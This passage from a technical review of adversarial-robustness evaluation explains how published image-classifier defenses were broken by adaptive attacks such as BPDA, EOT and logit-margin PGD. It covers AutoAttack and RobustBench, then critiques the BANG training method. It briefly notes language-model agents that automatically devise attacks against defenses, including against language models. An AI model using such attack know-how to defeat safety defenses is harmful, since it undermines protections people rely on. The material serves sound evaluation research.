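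An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools the network on half the images and a second attack fools it on the other half, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is zero.

### Re-evaluations in 2018 and 2020

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these techniques on papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They took the nine that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. Four of the seven show how large the drops were:

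| Defense | Method | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Turns each pixel value into a row of bits | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
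| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Moves the image toward more probable ones | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. The bits jump from 0 to 1, so they have no useful derivative. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy. A transfer attack had already reduced accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign. The attackers then used BPDA, replacing each jump with a ramp on the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 30%, below the 47% of a network with adversarial training alone.

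The designers of random resizing considered an attack that averaged over many random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". EOT carries out this attack by averaging over a sample of the choices. Defense-GAN was the one defense that was only partially broken. It uses a generative model to redraw each MNIST image before classifying it, and the attack succeeded on 45% of images.

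The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not reduce either defense's robust accuracy below what its paper had claimed.

By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included an adaptive attack, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 defenses they examined from leading conferences, 12 for images and one for speech recognition, without needing new techniques. Most of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, though at least three had not. Tramèr and colleagues thought the usual mistake was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one.

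Mixup inference is a defense that blends the input with randomly chosen images and averages the logits over the blends. Its designers tested it by running PGD several times and averaging the resulting perturbations, but if each perturbation comes from a failed attack, their average is unlikely to do much better. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the blending at every step, which reduced accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%. The same network without the defense had 42.5% accuracy.

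Another defense classified images by comparing the outputs of several networks (an ensemble) with a code word for each class. It had nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every image gray. The implementation passed the outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unstable, although the designers had taken the steady decline of accuracy with larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. Removing the unnecessary functions and attacking the logit margin reduced accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 budget from 57% to under 20%. Multi-targeted attacks with five random starts then reduced it to under 5%.

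Tramèr and colleagues leave open the possibility that some version of the ideas behind the 13 defenses improves robustness, but a convincing claim would need a strong adaptive evaluation. In all but one case, the defense's authors acknowledged that the attack worked.

### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Some of the broken defenses changed only the training loss, not the image or the network's architecture. They are the closest precedents for methods that alter the weight gradient.

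*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed a penalty on the difference between the logits of two images. Adversarial logit pairing uses an image and an adversarial example made from it, while clean logit pairing uses two ordinary training images and so needs no attack during training. Kannan and colleagues reported that pairing on clean images alone was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, clean pairing began as a way to separate the effect of pairing from that of adversarial training, and its success was unexpected. It led to logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits.

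The original networks were not released, so Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained their own, adding random noise to the training images as the original method does. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, they first ran PGD with its default settings of 40 steps of 0.01. They then searched for better settings and settled on 200 steps of about 0.2, repeated from up to 10,000 random starts.

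| MNIST network | Clean accuracy | Default PGD | Larger and more steps | Same, with 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

In this case, the masking arose because the loss surface around the images had many local maxima where PGD got stuck. Huge logits cannot explain it, because logit squeezing makes logits smaller. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to a loss above 2.3. At that loss, the true class has a probability below 10%, so one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability and the model misclassifies the image.

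SPSA, a standard check that attacks a network using gradients estimated from changes in the loss, also did badly. It left the two defended networks with 44.8% and 54.1% accuracy. It too follows a slope, so it can get stuck on a bumpy loss surface, and Mosbach and colleagues ran it from only one starting point.

The CIFAR-10 results show that a weak attack can make the less robust defense look better. Mosbach and colleagues used a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. Under default PGD, logit squeezing had 27.0% robust accuracy and adversarial training had 16.0%. Under their strongest attack, logit squeezing fell to 1.7% and adversarial training to 6.7%. Clean logit pairing fell from 2.8% to zero.

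*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that logit squeezing slightly improves robustness against gradient-free attacks. Logit squeezing may therefore provide a little real robustness, but far less than adversarial training does.

### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

The Max-Mahalanobis center loss replaces cross-entropy during training. The network turns each image into a list of features $g(x)$, and every class $i$ has a fixed center $\mu_i$ in the same space. Training pulls an image's features toward the center of its class. The network assigns a new image to the class with the nearest center.

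To run standard attacks, the designers applied a softmax to the negative distances $-\|g(x)-\mu_i\|$, treating them as logits. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. The cross-entropy gradient can round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic at gaps well below 200. This reminded them of defensive distillation, so they divided the logits by a constant. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, this reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. The attack's improvement was suspicious because dividing the logits by a constant doesn't change the model's predictions.

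They then dropped the softmax and attacked the rule that the classifier actually uses. For each wrong class $i$, they ran gradient descent on

$$\|g(x+\delta)-\mu_i\|_2^2,$$

which moves the features straight toward that class's center. Accuracy fell to under 0.5%. Rescaling the logits had repaired only part of the damage, so an evaluator who tries that one fix and finds some remaining robustness has not yet shown that the robustness is real.

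### Diversity training for ensembles

Diversity training applies to an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities. If the members make different mistakes, the reasoning goes, a small perturbation is less likely to fool them all. The training loss is

$$\sum_j L_j - \alpha H - \beta V^2,$$

where $L_j$ is the cross-entropy loss of member $j$ and $H$ is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is larger when they are more even. To compute $V$, one takes each member's probabilities for the wrong classes as a vector and measures the volume that these vectors span. The volume is larger when the members spread their remaining probability over different classes.

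The designers reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this loss that should mask gradients, but they found some of the results odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble had 30.4% robust accuracy, compared with 27.8% for a strong adversarially trained network. The designers' evaluation used only ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel that started at its original value could reach the edge of the budget only if all ten steps moved it in the same direction.

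Making the steps three times larger reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and repeating the attack three times reduced it to 7%. The images the model still classified correctly were then given to a different attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary toward the original. This attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

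For most of these images, the input gradient was good enough to find an adversarial example, but the original attack had stopped too early. A failed attack can therefore be misleading even without gradient masking, and checking the size of the gradients would not have revealed the problem.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many of these mistakes come from badly chosen attack settings. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove the choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four in their current form:

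1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that reduces its own step size when the loss stops improving.
2. Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at particular wrong classes. This loss does not depend on the scale of the logits.
3. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), also aimed at particular classes. It looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
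4. Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It needs the class scores but no gradients.

Croce and Hein chose different kinds of attack because some fail badly on certain networks where another still works. They tested more than 50 defended networks. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that they found lower robust accuracy than originally claimed in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

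RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers argue that one can mostly estimate robustness well without adaptive attacks, but only for certain kinds of network. They exclude randomized networks and networks whose input gradients are zero. AutoAttack would probably overestimate the robustness of these networks, but their exclusion does not prove that they lack robustness. A training method that produces zero input gradients still needs an adaptive evaluation. The maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders and want to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each network.

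Bunzel collected results for 186 adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard:

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured 47% accuracy under attack for adversarial training, at nearly the same budget as the first row. The best network in that row, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, now reaches 75.28%. Adversarial training has therefore improved a great deal, while the accuracy of most defenses that relied on masking fell to near zero.

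### A network that AutoAttack overrates

The randomized ensemble built by Boytsov and colleagues shows how wrong an automatic test can be. They put a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier and froze the classifier. They then trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, with a tiny learning rate of around one millionth. After training, the front end still returned almost the same image it received.

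This brief training was enough to hide the gradients. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD. With the front end, it had 88% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD from five random starts. The front end is an ordinary differentiable network with a shortcut connection, which usually helps gradients pass through. Boytsov and colleagues found no numerical faults. When they used BPDA to skip the front end on the backward pass, accuracy fell back to 0%.

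The ensemble consisted of three trained networks with front ends and picked one at random for every prediction or gradient. The version that kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack used classifiers that had already received some adversarial training with a budget of 2/255. The attacks below used a budget of 8/255 on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

| Accuracy | Single network | Randomized ensemble |
|---|---|---|
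| Clean images | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| After AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| After adding Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Adaptive attack | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The adaptive attack in the last row is simple. Boytsov and colleagues ran AutoAttack's Auto-PGD on the classifier without its front end, then gave the resulting images to the complete network.

Square Attack exposes much of the gradient masking in the single network, but in the ensemble the random choice of network disrupts it. AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses uses only gradient-based attacks, so Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack. Randomness alone does not explain the ensemble's apparent robustness. They also tested ensembles of three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no front ends, and AutoAttack gave slightly lower accuracy on these than the members' average under PGD.

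RobustBench's rules against zero gradients and randomness would exclude the randomized ensemble but not the single network, which has no random part and whose gradients are misleading but nonzero. AutoAttack's four attacks combined still overestimated the single network's robust accuracy by more than 25 points, so following these rules does not guarantee a reliable result.

### Automating adaptive attacks

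Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Researchers have since automated parts of the work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that combines known attacks, which Croce and Hein had done by hand.

Talluri's AUTO-ART, an open-source framework from 2026, contains more than 50 attacks. It first screens a network for gradient masking and then selects attacks, using a memory of earlier results. In tests on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, 92% of its gradient-masking flags were correct, but that figure does not show how many masked networks it missed. The framework chooses among existing attacks, so it would not by itself come up with a new loss like the one that broke the Max-Mahalanobis defense.

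Designing an attack for an unfamiliar defense is harder. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do it. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image defenses and 24 simpler ones from a self-study course. Each language model worked as an agent that could read files, run code and revise its attack. It had to make the defense run, make it differentiable, try FGSM and then extend the attack to PGD. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half its value on clean images.

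Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the published defenses, breaking 11 of 51. It got 31 to run in the required form and made 22 differentiable, and FGSM worked on 13. In one failed attempt, the agent wrote a substitute gradient that was just the sum of the pixels, which is technically a gradient but useless for finding adversarial examples. Where FGSM worked but PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found a fix. Old code was another obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

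Since these results from early 2025, agents have become able to invent attack methods as well as apply them. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised attacks against language models and outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The researchers propose making this kind of automated search the minimum test for any new defense.

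## Rebalancing gradients within a batch: the BANG method and its results

Batch Adjusted Network Gradients (BANG) is a training method that enlarges the small gradients in each batch, most of which come from images the network already classifies correctly. Rozsa, Günther and Boult introduced it in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG* in 2016, and the final version appeared at the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision in 2018. They proposed BANG as a way to make networks robust without adversarial examples, extra training images or much extra computation. They reasoned that once the network classifies an image correctly, the image has little effect on training, so it may stay close to the decision boundary, a problem they call evolutionary stalling.

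On MNIST, BANG reduced the success rate of FGSM from 90.3% to 1.7%, but the gradient was zero in nearly all the failed attacks. Any evidence of a real gain in robustness has to come from the paper's two other tests, one using random noise and the other using an attack that bypasses the softmax.

### How BANG rescales gradients

Ordinary training averages the weight gradients of all images in a batch. Misclassified images usually have much larger gradients than correctly classified ones, so a few of them can determine most of the update. BANG evens out the contributions separately at each layer:

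1. Run backpropagation as usual. For each image $i$, this gives the derivative of its loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Call the ℓ2 norm of this derivative $k_i$.
2. Find the largest of these norms in the batch, $K$.
3. Multiply image $i$'s weight gradient at this layer by $(K/k_i)^{r_i}$, where $r_i=\gamma(1-k_i/K)$.
4. Average the rescaled weight gradients, multiply the result by a constant $\beta$, and use it to update the layer's weights.

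For a layer with weights $\theta_l$, training therefore replaces the ordinary average gradient with

$$\beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{K}{k_i}\right)^{\gamma(1-k_i/K)}\nabla_{\theta_l}L_i ,$$

where $N$ is the number of images in the batch. The balancing strength $\gamma$ controls how much the small gradients grow. At $\gamma=0$ every factor is 1, which leaves ordinary training. The constant $\beta$ could differ between layers, but Rozsa and colleagues used one value for the whole network, so in their experiments it only changed the learning rate.

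BANG rescales only the weight gradients. Each layer still passes the unscaled derivative to the layer below, so the factors from different layers do not multiply together. An image can have a different factor at each layer. If each image had the same factor at every layer, BANG would amount to weighting each image's loss separately.

Take a batch of three images with $\gamma=0.8$ and norms of 1, 0.1 and 0.001 at some layer:

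| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm $k_i$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Exponent $r_i$ | 0 | 0.72 | 0.799 |
| Factor | 1 | 5.2 | 250 |
| Rescaled norm | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Share of the summed norms, before | 90.8% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of the summed norms, after | 56% | 30% | 14% |

Image A, which might be misclassified, still contributes most. Image C contributed almost nothing before rescaling, but the norm of its gradient is now a quarter of image A's. Rescaling does not change the directions of the gradients.

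When $k_i$ is much smaller than $K$, the rescaled norm is close to $K(k_i/K)^{1-\gamma}$. With $\gamma=0.8$, this is $K$ times the fifth root of $k_i/K$, so dividing an image's original norm by 100,000 divides its rescaled norm by about 10.

This suggests how BANG could produce blank gradients. In a two-class network, the derivative at the logits shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the logit margin. At a margin of 20, it is about $2\times10^{-9}$, so the image has almost no effect on ordinary training. If another image in the batch has a gradient norm near 1, BANG raises this image's norm to about 0.018, and training continues to reduce its loss. Training can do this by making the logits larger, which does not move the decision boundary but can eventually make the input gradient round to zero.

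The rescaling depends on the rest of the batch. If every image has a tiny gradient, $K$ is tiny too, and BANG does not restore the gradients to their earlier size. It also cannot restore a gradient that has rounded to zero, because the formula would require dividing by zero.

### The two networks and their training

Rozsa and colleagues tested BANG on two small networks that came with Caffe, a deep-learning framework. They trained LeNet, which has two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on MNIST for 10,000 steps with batches of 64 images. For CIFAR-10, they trained a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers for 20,000 steps with batches of 100.

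They added a Dropout layer, which randomly switches off units during training, to both architectures. In early experiments, BANG had tended to make LeNet overfit and be very confident even when it misclassified test images. Dropout reduced both problems, and the ordinary networks used for comparison also had a Dropout layer. The early overconfidence is consistent with very large logit margins, but the paper doesn't report logits.

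The BANG experiments used 13 values of $\beta$ and 13 of $\gamma$ for each dataset, with one network trained for each of the 169 combinations. The values of $\gamma$ ranged from 0.78 to 0.84 on MNIST and from 0.80 to 0.86 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 experiments halved $\gamma$ for misclassified images because this improved robustness in testing. The evaluation used each network's final weights instead of its best checkpoint. Fine-tuning a normally trained network with BANG gave far less robustness than using BANG from the start.

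The table compares an ordinary network with a BANG network on each dataset. The hot/cold attack is an earlier method from the same research group. The changes are average ℓ∞ sizes on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, computed only over images on which the attack succeeded.

| | Clean accuracy | FGSM success | FGSM change | Hot/cold success | Hot/cold change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.16% | 90.3% | 40.5 | 99.5% | 122.6 |
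| MNIST, BANG | 99.22% | 1.7% | 5.5 | 94.2% | 201.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 79.59% | 96.5% | 4.1 | 99.0% | 18.2 |
| CIFAR-10, BANG | 79.26% | 34.3% | 4.1 | 95.9% | 55.5 |

With suitable settings, the BANG networks were about as accurate on clean images as the ordinary ones, and the best were slightly more accurate, at 99.32% on MNIST and 80.43% on CIFAR-10. Other settings reduced accuracy somewhat. Because each setting had only one network, random initialization could explain part of these small differences, as Rozsa and colleagues note.

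### Why FGSM failed

FGSM normally uses a fixed perturbation size, but here it supplied only a direction. An attack succeeded if moving the image some distance in that direction changed its label while keeping the pixel values between 0 and 255. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) explain in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* that such an attack fails if either the direction is exactly zero for every pixel or no allowed step along it changes the label.

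Almost all failures on the MNIST networks, and most on CIFAR-10, were of the first kind. FGSM never tested any altered version of the images with blank gradients, so its failure on them doesn't show how close their nearest adversarial examples are.

The result is more suspicious because the attack had no size limit. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists an unlimited attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time as a warning sign. FGSM searches only along one straight line, so it can fail for other reasons, and it failed on nearly 10% of images even with the ordinary MNIST network. But it failed on more than 98% with the BANG network, and the blank gradients explain almost all of those failures.

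Where FGSM had a gradient to follow on the BANG network for MNIST, it needed an average change of only 5.5, compared with 40.5 on the ordinary network. The BANG average covers only the roughly 167 of 9,922 correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded, while the ordinary network's average covers about nine tenths of its images. Those 167 may well be the images with the smallest margins, whose gradients had not yet vanished, so the lower average does not show that BANG made the network more fragile.

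The successful FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 do set an upper bound on robustness. On the BANG network with 80.43% clean accuracy, FGSM succeeded on 45.9% of correctly classified images, with an average change of 2.04. Given that average, fewer than a quarter of the successful attacks could have needed a change of more than 8. At least 35% of the correctly classified images therefore had an adversarial example within the usual limit of 8/255, so the network's robust accuracy is at most about 52%. Stronger attacks could lower this bound a lot, because FGSM takes only one step and blank gradients had mostly disabled it.

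### What the hot/cold attack backpropagates

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) introduced the BANG paper's second attack, the hot/cold approach, in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*. The attack tries to move an image toward a chosen "hot" class and away from its current "cold" class. The BANG paper calls it "non-gradient-based". It does not use the gradient of the training loss, but it does use derivatives of the network.

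The attacker first runs the network and reads the logits $z$. Then the attacker builds a vector $\omega$ with one entry per class. The entry for the hot class $t$ is $|z_t|$, the entry for the current class $y$ is $-z_y$, and all others are zero. Backpropagation starts from this vector at the logits and carries it down to the pixels, giving the direction

$$d = |z_t|\,\nabla_x z_t - z_y\,\nabla_x z_y .$$

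The search moves the image along $d$ in steps of increasing size until the label changes. A binary search within the last step then finds the smallest change along $d$ that changes the label. The BANG experiments always used HC1, the version in which the hot class is the wrong class with the highest score.

HC1 starts its calculation at the logits, so a saturated softmax cannot blank its gradients. On the BANG network for MNIST, HC1 succeeded on 94.2% of images, compared with 1.7% for FGSM. The layers below the logits must therefore have passed usable derivatives for most images, which suggests that the softmax was the main cause of the blank gradients.

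But HC1 can still fail when a network's derivatives are misleading. In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa and colleagues wrote that FGSM and HC1 both rely on the network's internal state. So HC1 is a white-box attack that gets around only one kind of masking.

It is also a weak attack by later standards. It computes one direction at the original image and, unlike PGD, never corrects it. That direction isn't the steepest way to reduce the logit margin, because it weights the two classes by the size of their logits. If the current class has a logit of 40 and the hot class has 2, reducing the first counts 20 times as much as raising the second, although both reduce the margin equally.

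### Larger hot/cold distortions

HC1 nearly always succeeded against networks trained with BANG, but it needed larger changes to the images. The average change rose from 122.6 to 201.8 on MNIST and from 18.2 to 55.5 on CIFAR-10. The changes were also easier to see, as measured by the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) that Rozsa, Rudd and Boult had devised. PASS aligns the original and altered images, then compares their brightness, contrast and structure; a score of 1 means a perfect match. The average score for HC1 images fell from 0.75 to 0.49 on MNIST and from 0.97 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10.

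Larger logits alone could not produce this result. Multiplying all logits by 100 makes the entries of $\omega$ and the derivatives 100 times larger but leaves the direction $d$ unchanged, so the search would find the same adversarial image. BANG must have changed the network in some other way, possibly by moving the decision boundary away from the images.

Another possibility is that BANG made the derivatives at the original image less useful for finding the boundary, as defensive distillation seems to have done. Like any attack, HC1 gives only an upper bound on an image's distance to the boundary, and a worse search direction raises this bound even if the boundary hasn't moved.

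On MNIST, the bound is loose. Changing each pixel by at most 128 turns any image the same uniform gray, so the distance to the boundary is at most 128 for every image whose label differs from the gray image's. The most common digit makes up about 11% of the test set, so even if every image of that digit needed a change of 255, the average distance would be at most about 143. HC1's average of 201.8 is therefore at least 40% too high.

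The figure for the ordinary network is also a loose bound. FGSM fooled that network on 90% of images with an average change of 40.5, a third of what HC1 needed. HC1 needed more partly because it follows the raw derivatives instead of their signs, so it changes some pixels much more than others, and the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change. BANG may have increased the distance to the boundary, but comparing two such loose bounds cannot establish that it did.

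The CIFAR-10 results contain another reason for caution. Rozsa and colleagues list six BANG networks from their grid, shown here in order of FGSM success:

| Balancing strength $\gamma$ | FGSM success | Average hot/cold change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.855 | 34.3% | 55.5 |
| 0.840 | 34.9% | 48.4 |
| 0.845 | 35.0% | 59.8 |
| 0.800 | 41.3% | 61.1 |
| 0.800 | 41.7% | 64.3 |
| 0.805 | 45.9% | 77.3 |

Here, the networks that resisted FGSM better generally needed smaller hot/cold changes, almost the exact reverse of what one would expect if both attacks measured robustness. The three networks with the strongest balancing resisted FGSM best but needed the smallest hot/cold changes, as one would expect if a higher $\gamma$ mainly produced more blank gradients. The pattern comes from only six selected networks, which also differ in $\beta$, and on MNIST the two measures mostly agree. Still, it is a reason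 not to choose BANG's settings by their FGSM results.

### Random noise

The noise test does not use derivatives, so gradient masking cannot have affected it. For each dataset, Rozsa and colleagues compared one ordinary network with one BANG network, using 100 images per class that both had classified correctly at every stage tested. They added Gaussian noise to each image 1,000 times at every noise level and counted how often the predicted label changed.

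| | Standard deviation of the strongest noise | Ordinary network | BANG network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | About 20% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 46.0% | 39.1% |

The improvement on MNIST is large, and it sets BANG apart from some defenses that merely hid their gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tested several published defenses already known to have vanishing gradients and found that none improved performance in Gaussian noise. Scaling up a network's logits would not help with noise either, since it changes no decisions. So the BANG network for MNIST very probably learned differently shaped decision regions.

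On CIFAR-10 the gain is modest. A network trained in the 2019 paper directly on CIFAR-10 images with noise of nearly the same strength (a standard deviation of 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 38 on the scale used here) classified 77.5% of noisy test images correctly. The two experiments used different networks and counted errors differently, but adding noise to the training images is a simple alternative way to get this kind of robustness.

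Resistance to noise also does not imply resistance to an attacker. On a 28-by-28 image, noise with a standard deviation of 100 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 11 on the 0-to-1 scale, before any clipping of pixel values. Carlini and Wagner fooled an ordinary MNIST network with perturbations whose average length was 1.76. Most random directions do little harm even over long distances, but an attacker looks for the few harmful ones. Rozsa and colleagues described the strongest noise as far beyond imperceptible or adversarial, and used it as a more general test of stability.

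The MNIST noise test is the paper's best evidence that BANG did more than hide gradients, and the larger hot/cold distortions also support this. Neither result shows that the nearest adversarial example moved farther away, because the noise test samples typical directions instead of the worst one, and HC1 follows a single line.

### Later work by the same researchers

The BANG paper does not test the method against PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack, and no one else appears to have re-evaluated it. Rozsa and colleagues expected BANG's effectiveness to vary between attacks and left this question to future research. They also cited defensive distillation's failure in reply to the suggestion that distillation might balance gradients in a similar way.

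By August 2017, before the conference, the same three researchers had published an attack that would have made a better test. *Adversarial Robustness* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2017) introduced the logits optimized targeting system, or LOTS. It minimizes the squared distance between the logits and a chosen target vector, recomputing the input gradient at each of up to 500 steps. Like HC1, it bypasses the softmax, but it can follow a curved path to the boundary.

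They used LOTS against Openmax, a replacement for softmax that can also label an image as unknown. In one test, the attack tried to make Openmax classify an image of a marmot as each of the 999 other classes. It succeeded for 64.5% of them with a generic target of 100 for the chosen class and −100 for all others. It succeeded for 99.5% when the target was the average logit vector of real images from the chosen class, which Openmax compares images with. The improvement came from choosing a target that matched how the defense worked. The paper did not try LOTS on a BANG network.

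Two of the three researchers who developed BANG returned to robust training two years later. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, Rozsa and Boult (2019) replaced the ReLU with a function that rises and then falls, and tested it against six white-box attacks, including PGD and two Carlini-Wagner attacks. They described adversarial training as the best-performing defense published by then and did not mention BANG.

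Their results also show that resistance to FGSM can be weak evidence of robustness. Under FGSM, one of the new MNIST networks kept 68.1% accuracy, compared with 11.8% for an ordinary network with the same layers. Under PGD with the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, it kept only 2.4%. One-step attacks can be this misleading even on a network where they have a direction to follow, so BANG's FGSM results are even weaker evidence of robustness.

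Giving training images unequal weights has led to gradient masking in at least one other method, GAIR-AT. It reweights images within adversarial training, which is a much stronger defense than ordinary training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) tested GAIR-AT on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack's four component attacks. GAIR-AT held up against PGD and against Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but did much worse against AutoAttack's other three attacks, and the paper concluded that its gradients were masked. The paper's own method, ARoW, also treats images unequally during adversarial training, but it performed about the same under all four attacks, so reweighting does not always cause masking.

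### Tests that would settle the matter

Both BANG networks are tiny by current standards, so retraining them would take little compute. A good comparison would include several BANG networks with different random initializations, ordinary networks with the same Dropout layer, and at least one adversarially trained network. Every attack should use the same images, limited to those that all the networks classify correctly.

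Some of the ordinary networks should also be trained with a higher learning rate. In the three-image batch above, BANG increased the sum of the gradient norms by about 60%, so part of its effect might come from larger updates instead of better-balanced ones.

The evaluator could then run these tests:

1. **Repair FGSM.** Divide the logits by a constant before computing the loss, or calculate in 64-bit arithmetic, where the softmax still gives nonzero probabilities at margins of up to about 700. If FGSM's success rate on MNIST returned to around 90%, rounding would explain the original result.
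2. **Run PGD on the logit margin.** *Strength in Numbers* (2018) provides a good model. Its evaluation removed the softmax, attacked the difference between the true logit and the largest other one, and doubled the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. The attack should use many random starts, since clean logit pairing and logit squeezing looked much more robust without them.
3. **Measure the distance to the boundary.** The evaluator should run the Carlini-Wagner attack and the fast adaptive boundary attack of Croce and Hein, and keep the smallest change that any attack finds for each image.
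4. **Attack without the network's gradients.** Square Attack, the Boundary Attack and adversarial examples from the ordinary networks would show whether the gradient attacks had missed anything.

The third test is the most relevant to BANG's claim. Comparing the median distance over all images would avoid the flaw in the original averages, which left out every image on which an attack failed. If the median were clearly larger for BANG networks after all four tests, and the attacks gave similar results, the method would probably have moved the decision boundary. The gain could still be small, as it was for defensive distillation.

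Measuring robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets would show whether the gain was large enough to matter. A BANG network could do much better than an ordinary one under random noise and still lose almost all its accuracy under a strong attack, as networks trained with clean logit pairing did.

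## The theory that correctly classified examples stop learning too early

Evolutionary stalling, the theory that Rozsa and colleagues offer for BANG, has five steps:

1. Once a network classifies an image correctly, the image contributes little to the weight updates.
2. The decision boundary near the image therefore stops moving.
3. The image stays about as close to the boundary as it was when the network first got it right.
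4. A small perturbation is enough to push it back across.
5. Giving such images more influence would make training move the boundary away from them.

Correctly classified images do contribute little to the gradient, because the derivative of the cross-entropy loss shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$ as the logit margin $m$ grows. *Well-classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) criticizes cross-entropy on similar grounds and proposes an "encouraging loss" that gives these images more weight. An image close to the decision boundary is also, almost by definition, easy to push across it.

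It is much less clear that the boundary stops moving, or that giving correctly classified images more weight would move it in the right direction. Rozsa and colleagues also say they want flatter regions around the training images, but saturation can produce these without moving the boundary.

### The boundary keeps moving, but slowly

For linear classifiers, there is a theorem about what happens once every training image is on the correct side. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied gradient descent on data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. The cross-entropy loss then has no minimum, because longer weights always reduce it further. They proved that after $t$ steps the weights are

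$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The vector $\hat w$ defines the maximum-margin separator. Of all the boundaries through the origin that separate the classes, this one has the largest ℓ2 distance to the nearest training image.

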